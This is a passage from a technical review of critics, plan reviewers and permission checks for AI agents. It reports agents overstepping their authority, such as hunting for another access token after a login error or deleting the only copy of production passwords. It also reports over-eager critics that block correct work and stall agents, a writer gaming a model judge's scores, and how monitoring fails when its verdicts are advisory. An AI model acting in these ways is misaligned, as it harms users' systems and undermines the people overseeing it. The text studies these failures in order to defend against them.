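Those gains are measured by comparing a single answer with the result of several calls, so they show that the whole procedure can beat one answer, but not that the criticism caused the improvement. Gou and colleagues also cite a case in which Self-Refine lowered a code model's accuracy on mathematical programs. They attribute the drop to the model's unreliable feedback on whether its programs were correct.

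### A critic with tools

CRITIC gives the critic a source of evidence besides the draft. For a factual question, the model writes search queries, reads a short extract from the top result and uses it to criticise its answer. For a mathematical problem, it writes a program, and a Python interpreter returns the result or an error message. For offensive text, Perspective API, a service that rates toxicity, returns a score and the type of toxicity.

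Gou and colleagues also ran the same loop without the tools, which makes their results more informative than a before-and-after comparison. The table shows their figures for the version of ChatGPT available in early 2023. F1 measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer.

| Task | First answer | Critique without the tool | Critique with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ, factual questions (F1) | 64.3 | 67.3 | 74.9 |
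| TriviaQA, factual questions (F1) | 79.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| HotPotQA, factual questions (F1) | 42.8 | 46.1 | 52.9 |
| GSM8K, word problems (% correct) | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| SVAMP, word problems (% correct) | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| TabMWP, problems with tables (% correct) | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| Risk of toxic text (%, lower is better) | 19.2 | 22.3 | 4.0 |

Search made the clearest difference. F1 on the three sets of factual questions rose by an average of 7.7 points with search and 2.3 points without it. This makes sense, since a model that doesn't know a fact can't find it by rereading its answer.

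The interpreter mattered less for ChatGPT than for an older model, text-davinci-003. ChatGPT's average gain on the three sets of mathematical problems was 7.0 points with the interpreter and 5.5 without it. On GSM8K, text-davinci-003 gained 2.1 points with the interpreter and lost 1.8 without it. Gou and colleagues conclude that external feedback is crucial, but their mathematical results support this less strongly than their factual ones. In the toxicity test, Perspective API both guided the revisions and graded the final text, so the result shows that the loop can lower that service's score, but not that readers would find the text less offensive.

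Most of the benefit came in the first two or three rounds.

### Trained critics and OpenAI's code reviewer

A builder can also train a model specifically to find faults. OpenAI did this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which introduced CriticGPT. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to those written by humans in 63% of cases, and it caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code. It also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer.

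*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a later reviewer, built for everyday use, as part of its Codex coding models. The reviewer checks pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) and comments on the bugs it finds.

A reviewer has to balance two measures. *Recall* is the share of real bugs that it reports, which equals one minus the miss rate. *Precision* is the share of its reports that are correct, which depends on both the false-alarm rate and how common bugs are. For example, if 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty, a reviewer that flags 80% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones would flag 40 faulty changes and 95 sound ones. Its precision would be about 30%.

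Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time, and a reviewer nobody uses catches nothing. They express the value of reporting a possible bug as:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose fixing a bug early saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to another 10 minutes through distraction and lost trust. If the reviewer is 80% sure of the bug, reporting it is worth 48 − 5 − 2 = 41 minutes. At 20%, it is worth 12 − 5 − 8 = −1 minute, so the reviewer should not report it. Even a correct comment can have negative value. For example, pointing out a typo in a private notebook may save the author less time than it takes to read the comment.

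How readily a critic should report possible faults depends on how much damage a missed bug would do. In the billing migration, where one mistake could corrupt every invoice, even a 20% chance of a fault would justify a check. Trębacz and colleagues let developers adjust this with written instructions, anywhere from reporting only critical faults to reporting as many as possible.

Earlier reviewers usually saw only the *diff*, the lines that a change adds or removes, sometimes with a little surrounding code. This is fast, but it hides the code that depends on those lines. Given only the diff, GPT-5 found many important bugs but also raised many false alarms. When Trębacz and colleagues let it read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms. In the billing example, a reviewer with access to the repository could find the refund code, and running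 the migration on test data would expose the missing cents. Training the model for code review improved the results further.

The evidence from deployment is large in scale but indirect. By October 2025, OpenAI's code reviewer was checking more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. Inside the company, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This suggests that many comments are useful, but it doesn't measure accuracy, since an author may ignore a correct comment or follow a wrong one. It also doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer missed. Both figures come from OpenAI, which is reporting on its own product.

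Trębacz and colleagues tested recall separately, using bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The reviewer found many of the serious bugs even with a small fraction of the tokens the generator had used, but the test could not count bugs that the earlier reviewer had missed. Recall fell faster on Codex's own code than on human code as they reduced the reviewer's tokens. The same underlying model wrote and reviewed that code, so they monitor whether it learns to get past its own review, though they have no direct way to measure this.

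They advise against using one critic for both training and deployment. During training, an automatic check rewards or penalises a model's code, and it can tolerate false alarms to catch more errors. It can also use information about the task that a deployed reviewer would not have. The deployed reviewer has to work out what an unfamiliar developer intended and avoid wasting their time.

Critics can also learn from whether their advice works. *Critic-CoT* (Zheng, Lou and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-70B to check each step of a mathematical solution and revise from the first step it judges wrong. The training data included a critique of a wrong solution only if the resulting revision reached the correct answer, and a critique of a correct solution only if it found no errors. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents. Its critic, Caddie,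 comments during an attempt and learns from whether the agent goes on to succeed, while the agent's weights stay fixed. The builder can call Caddie at a set step or at random, or let the agent decide when to call it.

### Whether the critique helps or only the extra sample

A fair test of a critic needs two controls. The first uses the same amount of computation to generate independent answers and picks the most common one. The second, described in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026), gives the reviser the draft without any feedback. If the reviser improves the draft just as much this way, the critique contributed nothing.

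*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) used the first control. It compared three rounds of Self-Refine (seven model calls) with a majority vote among independent answers, counting every token Self-Refine generated and allowing the vote the same number. The tests used three small Qwen2.5 models on 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | One answer | Self-Refine | Majority vote at the same cost |
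|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

Self-Refine scored 3.6 to 6.3 points below the majority vote in all six cases. Three of the differences remained statistically significant after Mirzaei corrected for testing several methods. In five cases, Self-Refine scored the same as a single answer, so the six extra calls either changed no answers or made as many wrong as they corrected.

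Mirzaei also gave each model eight of its own answers and asked it to choose the best. For the two smaller models, taking the most common of the eight answers was more accurate by 5.3 to 17.3 points. For the 7B model the gap was 2.0 points or less, too small to distinguish from zero, so larger models may judge well enough to close it. The experiment provides no direct evidence about today's strongest models. It also covers only problems with short answers that a program can count, whereas drafts of a migration script or an essay have no majority answer.

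For programs, tests can replace a vote. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) compared repairing a program with writing new ones, using the same number of samples. Repair was not always better, especially with few samples, and the study could not predict when repair would help.

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *Refining Over Resampling*. Their method writes eight solutions, puts each through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, and then takes a majority vote. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% with this method, compared with 29.4% for a vote among eight unrevised solutions. But the method used 104 model calls, compared with 8 for the plain vote, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not compare the two at equal compute.

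When tested without the critique, the 1.5B model still scored 55.6%, so the critique accounts for 2.4 of the 28.6 points the model gained over the plain vote. A 7B model trained on mathematics reached 80.4% accuracy without the critique and 81.6% with it. In this experiment, most of the improvement evidently came from the extra rewriting.

Critiques seem more valuable when they add new information. Gou and colleagues compared CRITIC with generating new answers and keeping the best. CRITIC gave the exact correct answer more often, by 4.5 percentage points with one model and 3.3 with the other. CRITIC used the answer key to revise only wrong answers, and the alternative used it to pick the best one, so neither figure measures performance in deployment. CRITIC also had search results that the alternative lacked, so the gain may come more from the retrieved facts than from the criticism.

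RAIL Guard tests whether a model repairs its output better when it is told why the output failed. Verma and colleagues took 426 outputs that had scored below 7 out of 10 and allowed up to three further tries. Without feedback, 49.1% reached the passing score, compared with 60.3% when the same model received the evaluation. Almost all the outputs failed on three of the eight qualities, including transparency, and rewriting barely helped. On the other five, 79.8% passed without feedback and 86.6% passed with it.

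Feedback therefore seems to help a model satisfy this evaluator. But Verma and colleagues did not give each method the same resources, and they used RAIL's own scores both to guide the repairs and to judge whether they had worked. An independent grader might have found a smaller difference, or none. Verma and colleagues also work for the company that builds RAIL Guard.

A trained critic may be most useful for rejecting answers. On MATH-500, revising with Critic-CoT raised accuracy from 57.6% to 57.8%, a gain of one problem. A majority vote among 96 solutions scored 64.6%, which rose to 66.6% when the same critic first discarded suspect solutions. An unfiltered vote among 512 solutions reached only 65.4%. Filtering therefore also used less compute than the larger vote, unless checking a solution took more than four times as much compute as writing one. The filtered vote beat the larger one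 by 1.2 points, or six problems, so the result needs replication, but it suggests testing a critic as a filter before using it to guide revisions.

### Failures and how they show in logs

A critic that approves everything is easy to miss because the system appears to run smoothly. In Mirzaei's experiment, Reflexion was supposed to retry whenever the model judged its answer wrong, but the 1.5B model approved every answer, so Reflexion never retried. The problem was visible in the logs, where the method averaged 323 generated tokens per question on GSM8K, close to the 292 for a single answer. A builder should record how often the critic approves the first draft and how many rounds each task takes. An approval rate near 100% could mean that the drafts are excellent, so it is also worth testing the critic on drafts with known faults.

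Critics that invent faults, by contrast, raise a new objection to each revision, authors dismiss their comments, and drafts that passed their tests begin to fail. In RAIL Guard's same-model repairs, 21 of the 169 outputs that never reached the passing score ended up worse than they started. Requiring the critic to supply an input that triggers the fault makes its claims easier to check. The claim about the missing cents meets this requirement, because anyone can run the division, but for the claim about negative totals the critic can only point to a value and assert that it is invalid.

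Cosmetic edits change a draft's wording but leave the answer or the test results the same. The identical scores in Mirzaei's table are consistent with cosmetic edits, although edits that cancelled each other out could also explain them. Huang and Zhou warn that without a stopping rule, the reviser may also alternate between two versions. Comparing each draft with all the earlier ones, not just the previous one, will reveal this.

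The generator can also learn to raise the critic's score without improving the output, even though its weights never change. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise essays in response to a model judge's comments and scores. The judge's scores kept rising while human ratings of the essays stalled or fell. The problem was worse when the judge and writer saw the same history of drafts and comments than when they saw different histories. In an agent's logs, the problem appears as a critic's score that rises every round while a second judge, which sees only the current draft, finds no improvement. The second judge needs to stay out of the revision loop, because the generator may otherwise learn to raise its scores in the same way.

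### Side effects that the critic cannot see

Reviewing an output doesn't protect against harm the agent caused while producing it. To write its migration script, the billing agent may have run a slow query that blocked payments on the live database, copied customer records into a temporary file or sent a colleague an email. A critic that reads only the script would not detect any of this. Preventing such damage would require a reviewer to approve each action before it runs.

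A critic with tools can also cause side effects. If it tests the draft migration by running it, the critic needs a copy of the database and no access to the live one, because the test could otherwise corrupt the invoices.

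## Criticizing a plan or action before carrying it out

A critic can also review the agent's plan or next action before the agent carries it out. This section covers critiques that aim to improve the plan or action but leave the agent free to act, rather than checks that can forbid an action.

A critic of the billing agent's plan might object that PostgreSQL locks a table while rewriting it, so customers won't be able to pay during the migration. If the critic is right, the agent can move the migration to a quiet hour by changing one line of the plan. Without that change, the company would discover the problem through an outage.

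### Predicting an outcome that does not exist yet

The objection about the lock is a prediction. Nobody has run the migration, so the critic has no error message to read, and the length of the outage depends on the size of the table and the traffic at that hour. The critic has to pick out the few failures that would happen from the many that could, whereas after a crash it would have one known failure to explain. False alarms are also harder to notice before a run, because once the agent revises its plan, nobody finds out how the original would have turned out.

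However, hindsight has an advantage because the outcome is known, not simply because it comes later. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed at each of 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding changes to real codebases. One estimate came before the work and was based on the task description and the code. Another came afterwards and was based on the finished patch, without test results.

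The estimates were far too high both before and after the work. After reading the patches, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated an average 73% chance of success, but only 35% of them worked. Kaddour and colleagues measured how well the estimates separated successes from failures using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. The models scored 0.53 to 0.64 before the work and 0.51 to 0.58 after it, where guessing would score 0.5. The before-and-after differences are not statistically significant, and they give no sign that seeing the patch helped. In one task, the early estimate was 45% because the agent might not know the exact name of a browser setting. The later reviewer saw a plausible patch and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

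Even an accurate forecast may not improve an agent's choices. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents try actions in an exact copy of their environment before acting in the real one. The tasks included grid puzzles, navigation and moving objects with a robot arm. Most of the models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average when the copy was available. Some hardly ever used it, and others misread the results. Qian and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is deciding when to simulate, interpreting the result and acting on it.

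### Preparing an alternative for each action

An early attempt at critique before action came from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Devil's Advocate*. They built an agent for websites that works as follows:

1. The model writes a plan as a list of subtasks.
2. It proposes an action for the current subtask.
3. Before executing the action, the harness prompts the model with "If your answer above is not correct, instead, the next action should be:" and stores one or more alternatives.
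4. The harness executes the original action, and the model judges whether the result fits the subtask.
5. If it does not, the agent returns to the earlier page and takes a stored alternative.
6. If the alternatives run out before the task is complete, the model writes a new plan from its notes.

The paper describes the third step as anticipating failure, but the model is prompted only for another action and never has to state what might go wrong. In one task, the agent had to find the colour of a picture frame a customer had bought in September 2022, and more than one order could have included it. The agent opened the first of these orders, found no picture frame, went back and opened another.

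The method therefore speeds up recovery from the first mistake but doesn't prevent it. This is harmless when an agent opens the wrong page, but if the billing agent runs a faulty migration, it can't undo the damage by returning to the previous screen.

The agent ran on GPT-4 and attempted the 812 tasks of WebArena, a set of simulated websites. After seven rounds it had solved 23.5%, compared with 19.8% for an agent that planned and acted without stored alternatives. A tree search whose alternatives came from sampling the model repeatedly solved 22.7%, so the special prompt accounted for at most about seven extra solved tasks. The prompt had a clearer effect on replanning. The agent revised its plan an average of 0.64 times per task, compared with 1.16 for the tree search and 2.03 for the simpler agent.

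### How PreFlect reviews a plan

PreFlect, published in February 2026, is by a different team, although its first author is also named Wang. Its reviewer checks the whole plan instead of the next action, using a list of mistakes agents have made before. Wang and colleagues argue that without such a list, a critic's predictions become speculative.

They built the list once, before any of the test tasks:

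1. They took 100 questions from HotPotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts, and ran a GPT-4.1 agent three times on each.
2. They kept the 32 questions on which the agent had both succeeded and failed. Since the question was the same, the difference had to lie in what the agent did.
3. Gemini 3 Pro compared the successful and failed trajectories and wrote 68 diagnoses of errors that better planning could have avoided.
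4. A model merged these into four types, and the researchers removed one that concerned single search queries rather than plans.

The three remaining types are insufficient constraint verification, ineffective tool selection and shallow content verification. The first covers plans in which the agent settles on an answer without checking every condition in the question. For example, one question was about an actor from *Sleepy Hollow* who was also in the final six Harry Potter films. In a failed attempt, the agent chose Richard Griffiths, who was in *Sleepy Hollow* but only some of those six films. In a successful attempt, it checked that condition and found Michael Gambon. In the second type, the agent keeps using a tool that has repeatedly failed. In the third, it relies on search snippets without opening the pages.

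When the agent works on a new task, PreFlect adds these steps to the ordinary loop:

1. The agent writes a plan.
2. A "reflector", a separate call to the same model, reads the task, the plan, the available tools, a summary of the actions so far and the error list. It returns "pass" or "fail", with at most two critical errors and a quotation from the plan as evidence for each.
3. If the plan fails, the reflector rewrites it, using examples of earlier attempts that made the same error and others that avoided it.
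4. The agent carries out the plan. Before each step, it considers whether the plan is still working.
5. If progress has stalled, the agent calls a re-planning function and reports the obstacle. The new plan goes through the same review.

The agent has at most 20 steps. The harness forces a plan update if the agent hasn't made one by step 6, and again if it hasn't made one between steps 7 and 12. The paper's overview describes review and revision as repeating until the plan passes, but its implementation notes describe a single diagnosis followed by a single revision, which would leave the revised plan unreviewed.

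In one test task, the agent had to find the meaning of a symbol on a personal website that no longer existed. It spent 14 steps on dead links and irrelevant results, then proposed retrieving the site's banner image from an internet archive. The reflector objected that the browsing tool could not fetch images and suggested extracting the text of the archived page instead. That text mentioned a glossary of the symbols, where the agent found the answer.

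### The comparison on GAIA

Wang and colleagues tested PreFlect on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. They added each method to the same agent framework, Smolagents, with the same tools. The number of solved tasks, worked out from the percentages, is in brackets.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
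| Base agent | 46.06% (76) | 50.30% (83) |
| With Reflexion | 49.70% (82) | 52.73% (87) |
| With Self-Refine | 49.70% (82) | 50.91% (84) |
| With PreFlect | 58.18% (96) | 59.39% (98) |

PreFlect solved 14 more tasks than either rival with GPT-4.1, and 11 more than the better of the two with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each figure comes from one attempt per task, so chance could explain part of the gap. If the runs were independent, the margin of error on the difference between two methods would be about 11 percentage points, which is larger than PreFlect's lead over Reflexion. Comparing the methods task by task would narrow that margin. The gain is more credible because it appeared with both models and in a second framework, OWL, where adding PreFlect raised the score with GPT-4.1 from 50.30% to 60.61%.

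PreFlect did not lead in every test. On the hardest GAIA tasks, it raised the GPT-4.1 agent's successes from 5 to 10 out of 26, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro it only matched Reflexion. On 100 short factual questions from SimpleQA, it led with GPT-4.1 but tied with Self-Refine when the agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Running the GPT-4.1 agent on all the GAIA tasks cost $46.31 without PreFlect and $54.48 with it, an increase of 17.64%. The extra $8.17 comes to about 41 cents for each additional task solved. Building the error list required another 300 agent runs and the diagnoses, but developers can reuse the list.

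### Whether timing explains the gain

Wang and colleagues present these results as evidence for reflecting before acting rather than afterwards. Their own ablations, which removed one part of PreFlect at a time, suggest a different interpretation.

| Version, with GPT-4.1 | GAIA score | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 49.70% | 82 |
| PreFlect without the error list | 50.30% | 83 |
| PreFlect without re-planning | 51.52% | 85 |
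| PreFlect | 58.18% | 96 |

Without its error list, PreFlect still reviewed every plan before carrying it out and could still re-plan, but it solved only one more task than Reflexion. Reviewing before acting instead of afterward therefore helped little by itself. With the list, PreFlect solved 13 more tasks. Re-planning mattered almost as much, as PreFlect solved 11 fewer tasks without it.

Both parts depend on hindsight. The list summarises past failures on other tasks, and re-planning responds to what has already gone wrong on the current one. In the example of the vanished website, the reflector could draw on a record of 14 unsuccessful steps. PreFlect is better described as applying past outcomes to a new plan than as pure foresight.

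The list also contains information that the rival methods did not receive. One example is that the page-visiting tool gets an error from Wikipedia, but another tool can read the same address. The GAIA agent used these tools, so part of PreFlect's gain may come from practical advice about the agent's environment. A stronger model than GPT-4.1 wrote the diagnoses, which could also have helped.

Giving Reflexion and Self-Refine the same list would be a fairer test of timing. Another control would be to put the list in the planner's prompt and leave out the reflector. If that agent solved as many tasks, the builder could skip the extra calls.

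### When the critic flags three quarters of all plans

With GPT-4.1 on GAIA, the reflector found a critical error in 74.44% of the plans it reviewed. Of these errors, 64.92% were insufficient constraint verification and 32.84% were ineffective tool selection. Wang and colleagues conclude that most plans had critical errors and that the agent loses important details when it plans at a high level.

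Another possible explanation for the rate is that a short plan rarely lists every check the agent will make, so a critic looking for missing checks can object to almost any plan, even if the agent might have made those checks anyway. The base agent solved 46% of the tasks with no reflector, which suggests that many of the flagged plans would have worked. The two percentages are not directly comparable, though, because PreFlect also reviews the new plans the agent writes after getting stuck, and those come disproportionately from difficult tasks.

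An experimenter could test whether the flags were right by carrying out each flagged plan in its original form, several times, in an environment that resets. If flagged plans fail no more often than plans that passed, the flags don't help identify bad plans. The experimenter should also run the revised versions. If flagged plans fail more often than plans that passed, but the revisions fail as often as the originals, the critic can recognise a bad plan but can't repair it.

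A judge can also assess the plan without knowing the outcome. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) has a model score the initial plan given only the goal and the available tools, so a lucky success can't make a poor plan look good. But the score is still a model's judgement, and a judge biased towards long, cautious plans could agree with a reflector that has the same bias.

The total number of solved tasks hides a further problem, because a critic can rescue some attempts and ruin others. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, separate the two by running the same tasks with and without a critic. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails without the critic, *r* the share of those failures that the critic turns into successes, and *d* the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then:

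change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

The critic helps only if *p*, the share of tasks the agent fails without it, is greater than *d* / (*r* + *d*), where *r* is the share of those failures it rescues and *d* is the share of successes it ruins. Suppose an agent fails 54% of its tasks, and a critic rescues 30% of the failures and ruins 10% of the successes. The success rate rises by 16.2 − 4.6 = 11.6 points. If the critic rescues the same 30% but ruins 40% of the successes, the success rate falls by 2.2 points. PreFlect's net gain of 20 tasks over the base agent could mean 20 rescued and none ruined, or 35 rescued and 15 ruined. In the second case, a company that already relied on the agent for those 15 tasks would find that it now fails them.

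### Google's Planning Critic and tests by other groups

Companies have started to use plan critics in products. In January 2026, Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) announced a second agent for Jules, its coding agent. The critic reviews and refines every plan that does not need a person's approval, before Jules runs any code. Google reports that the critic reduced task failure rates by 9.5% and made the planning phase slightly longer.

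The announcement gives no original failure rate, number of tasks or method of comparison. If the 9.5% reduction is relative, as the wording suggests, a failure rate of 20% would fall to 18.1%, or about two fewer failures per hundred tasks. The announcement is also the company's account of its own product, and it doesn't show whether the critic spoiled plans that would have worked.

Other groups have tested related critics, with mixed results. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence. It tested three models on 400 tasks in two simulated tool environments, comparing how each performed when it acted directly, followed a plan it had written first, or followed a refined version of that plan. Refinement improved both the plans and the results of carrying them out. Because some runs used an unrefined plan, the comparison separates the benefit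 of criticism from the benefit of planning. Refinement helped much more with complete plans than with plans for the next one to three actions, where further reflection could lead the model to change a correct decision.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* uses a stricter test, in which a hidden formal model of the task determines whether each action is possible and what it changes. An impossible action ends the attempt. An agent with a critic that judged each proposed action did no better than a plain ReAct agent, and neither did one with a memory of its reflections. No agent solved more than 40% of the solvable tasks when it had to act step by step.

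The agents in that study mostly acted without first looking up the current state of the environment, although they had a tool for doing so. Without that information, a critic has to guess whether an action is possible. This suggests replacing the critic's predictions with questions that the billing agent can answer safely. To judge whether the lock will last too long, the critic can request the table's size and a timed run on a copy.

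### Speculation, paralysis and rigid plans

A speculative objection describes something that could happen, with no evidence that it will. For example, a critic might warn that the database could lose its connection halfway through the migration, which is true of every migration. Telling a model to look harder for faults can produce more of these objections without making them more accurate. When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewers to hunt for bugs in finished patches, GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates of success by about 12 points for patches that failed and 11 for patches that worked, so it became more doubtful overall but no better at telling the two apart. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 lowered their estimates more for the patches that failed, but the difference was not statistically significant. PreFlect's requirement to quote the faulty part of the plan helps somewhat, but a quotation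 can't show that the predicted failure would occur.

Frequent objections can also stop an agent from finishing. Vasudev and colleagues trained a small critic to predict, during an attempt, whether the agent would fail. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the latest action or added a warning. This critic monitored execution and did not review plans, but its results show that interruptions can reduce an agent's success rate. It predicted failure well on held-out tasks, with an AUROC of 0.94. Yet on HotPotQA it lowered the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38.5% at best, and on 30 GAIA tasks it helped none of the three models tested.

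Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was often already right. After a single rollback, the agent often abandoned a correct answer and started an unnecessary search, which triggered more interruptions. Better prediction wouldn't have solved the problem, because the researchers calculated that intervening only in attempts that would otherwise fail would have produced a gain of just 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA. In ALFWorld, where the agents already failed most tasks, the critic did help slightly, by at most 2.8 points.

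An agent with a plan critic can keep revising its plan and never start. PreFlect prompts its reflector to be lenient once the agent has tried everything it can, even if the plan still looks flawed. A builder can also limit the number of revisions and require each new objection to cite something that has changed since the previous objection.

A plan that has passed review can make the agent too rigid. *The Default Trap* (2026) tested how tool-using agents are affected by a plan that specifies which information to look up first. The plans strongly steered that first choice in most cases, but their effect on task success ranged from a loss of 19.4 points to a gain of 8.3. In one set of tasks, Gemini succeeded every time without a plan, 86.1% of the time with one plan, and 80.6% of the time with another.

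Wang and colleagues raise the same concern to explain why PreFlect does much worse without re-planning. A carefully revised plan can leave the agent unable to recover from a small error during execution. One remedy is to write the plan's assumptions next to its steps. If the billing agent's plan includes "rewrite the table, assuming the test copy took under five minutes", a test copy that takes forty minutes signals that the agent should stop and re-plan.

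## Allowing or blocking each action before it runs

Unlike a plan critic, a permission check can stop the agent, because the harness holds back selected actions until an evaluator allows or blocks them. The evaluator only has to decide whether the billing agent's command may run now, not how to improve the migration.

### The permission procedure

1. Intercept the call. The harness reads the proposed tool call, with its arguments, before executing it.
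2. Decide whether it needs review. Fixed rules let through calls that can do little harm, such as reading a file, and refuse any that the company never allows.
3. Judge the remaining calls on two questions: whether the policy forbids the effect, and whether the user's request authorises it.
4. Allow the call, refuse it with a reason, or ask a person.
5. After a refusal, return the reason to the agent so that it can look for a safer route. After repeated refusals, stop and call a person.

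Suppose an engineer asks the billing agent to "fix the nightly job", and the agent proposes `psql -h billing-prod -f migrate.sql`. The command changes a database, so the fixed rules send it to review. The policy forbids structural changes to a live database without explicit approval, and the engineer didn't mention the live database. The evaluator blocks the command and explains why. The agent then proposes running the same script on the test copy, which is a new call and goes through the same procedure.

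### Advice and binding verdicts

A verdict is *advisory* if the harness passes it on and continues regardless. It is *binding* if the harness won't execute the call without approval. The same model with the same prompt can produce either kind, since the difference lies in the harness code. If an evaluator flags a share *f* of harmful actions and the harness stops a share *h* of those it flags, the share that gets through is:

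1 − *f* × *h*

With an advisory verdict, *h* is close to zero, and a better evaluator hardly helps.

*Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) tested this by planting an unwanted step in agents' plans and changing only what the harness did with the auditor's flags. Agents carried out the unwanted goal in 48.3% of 203 runs when the harness merely logged the flags, and in 10.8% of 194 runs when any flag halted the run. In a separate set of runs with five commercial models, halting reduced the rate to 2% or less, and each model wrongly stopped at most 2% of 50 harmless tasks.

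The numbers don't fit the formula exactly. The auditor flagged about 71% of the planted steps, so at least 29% should have survived even with halting, but fewer did. Perhaps the auditor had several chances to flag a step, or the agents sometimes dropped it themselves. The experiment is good evidence that making a verdict binding matters, but weaker evidence for the size of the effect.

The harness also has to be able to parse a binding verdict. On a larger set of 200 tasks, the unwanted goal still succeeded in 31.7% of one model's runs with halting switched on, because the harness couldn't parse that model's flags. A builder can avoid this by accepting only a fixed "allow" answer and treating anything else, including a hedged or missing verdict, as a refusal.

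Written rules are also advisory, however firmly worded. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a 278-word rules file for coding agents and a simple filter in front of a mock web service. With the filter in place, agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it, and the filter blocked every one. Forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs with a neutral file and no filter. These counts are too small to show whether the rules changed the agents' behaviour, and because of a scripting error, no agent with the rules file was tested without the filter. The rules file did clearly lower the hidden-test score of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, from 99.0% to 67.7%, because the agent followed a rule that clashed with its tasks.

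### Over-eager actions and honest mistakes

An agent can do damage while trying to help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on an internal log of such incidents, including an attempt to run migrations against a production database. An *over-eager* action serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. For example, one agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for another access token. In an *honest mistake*, the agent misjudges what its action will affect, perhaps because it assumes a shared resource is a test copy.

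Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured how often agents exceed their authority on ordinary requests. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files and `.env.old`, the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four agent products deleted the passwords. On paired scenarios, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the prompt didn't specify what the agent was allowed to do, and in none when it did. Instructions can therefore have a large effect, but the agent can still disregard them.

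The rate of over-eager runs also varied with the product around the model, from 1.1% to 27.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Rates were lowest in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. The products differ in other ways too, so asking may not explain the whole gap.

The evaluator has to compare an action with the user's request to recognise that it is over-eager, but it needs facts about the environment to recognise an honest mistake. If the agent proposes a migration on `billing-2`, for example, the evaluator cannot tell from the request whether that is the test copy. Deliberate evasion is a harder problem, and OpenAI warns against relying on its reviewer to stop an agent that hides its intentions.

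### A fixed program as evaluator

The evaluator that needs the least compute is a fixed program. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) built one for shell commands. It checks whether the tool exists, runs the shell's own syntax check, and compares the command's options with those in the tool's help text. Althoubi tested it on 9,930 commands, divided equally among five groups: valid commands, commands naming a tool that wasn't installed, commands with broken syntax, commands with an invalid long option, and commands with an invalid short option.

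| Checks | Invalid commands caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Program exists | 25.5% | 0% |
| Program exists, syntax | 50.0% | 0% |
| Program exists, syntax, options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| The same, skipping ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The first two checks raised no false alarms because they test exactly the property that makes the command invalid. They caught half of the errors because half of those in the benchmark were of those kinds, so the share in real use could be quite different. All 198 false alarms came from the options check, when the program had failed to extract a genuine option from the help text. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command that fails either of the first two checks and only warning about a suspicious option. Skipping ambiguous options caused no missed errors here, but the benchmark contained no invalid options of that type.

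A second experiment tested file edits, where a wrong action may raise no error. Althoubi took 640 edits to Python files and simulated changes to each file between the moment the agent read it and the moment its edit arrived. When an edit identified the lines to replace by number, shifting the file by one line silently corrupted 99.1% of files. When an edit quoted the code to be replaced and the harness required an exact, unique match, it never landed in the wrong place, but only 17.6% of these edits succeeded once the file had changed. A failed edit is easier to deal with than a silent corruption, since the agent learns about it and can reread the file.

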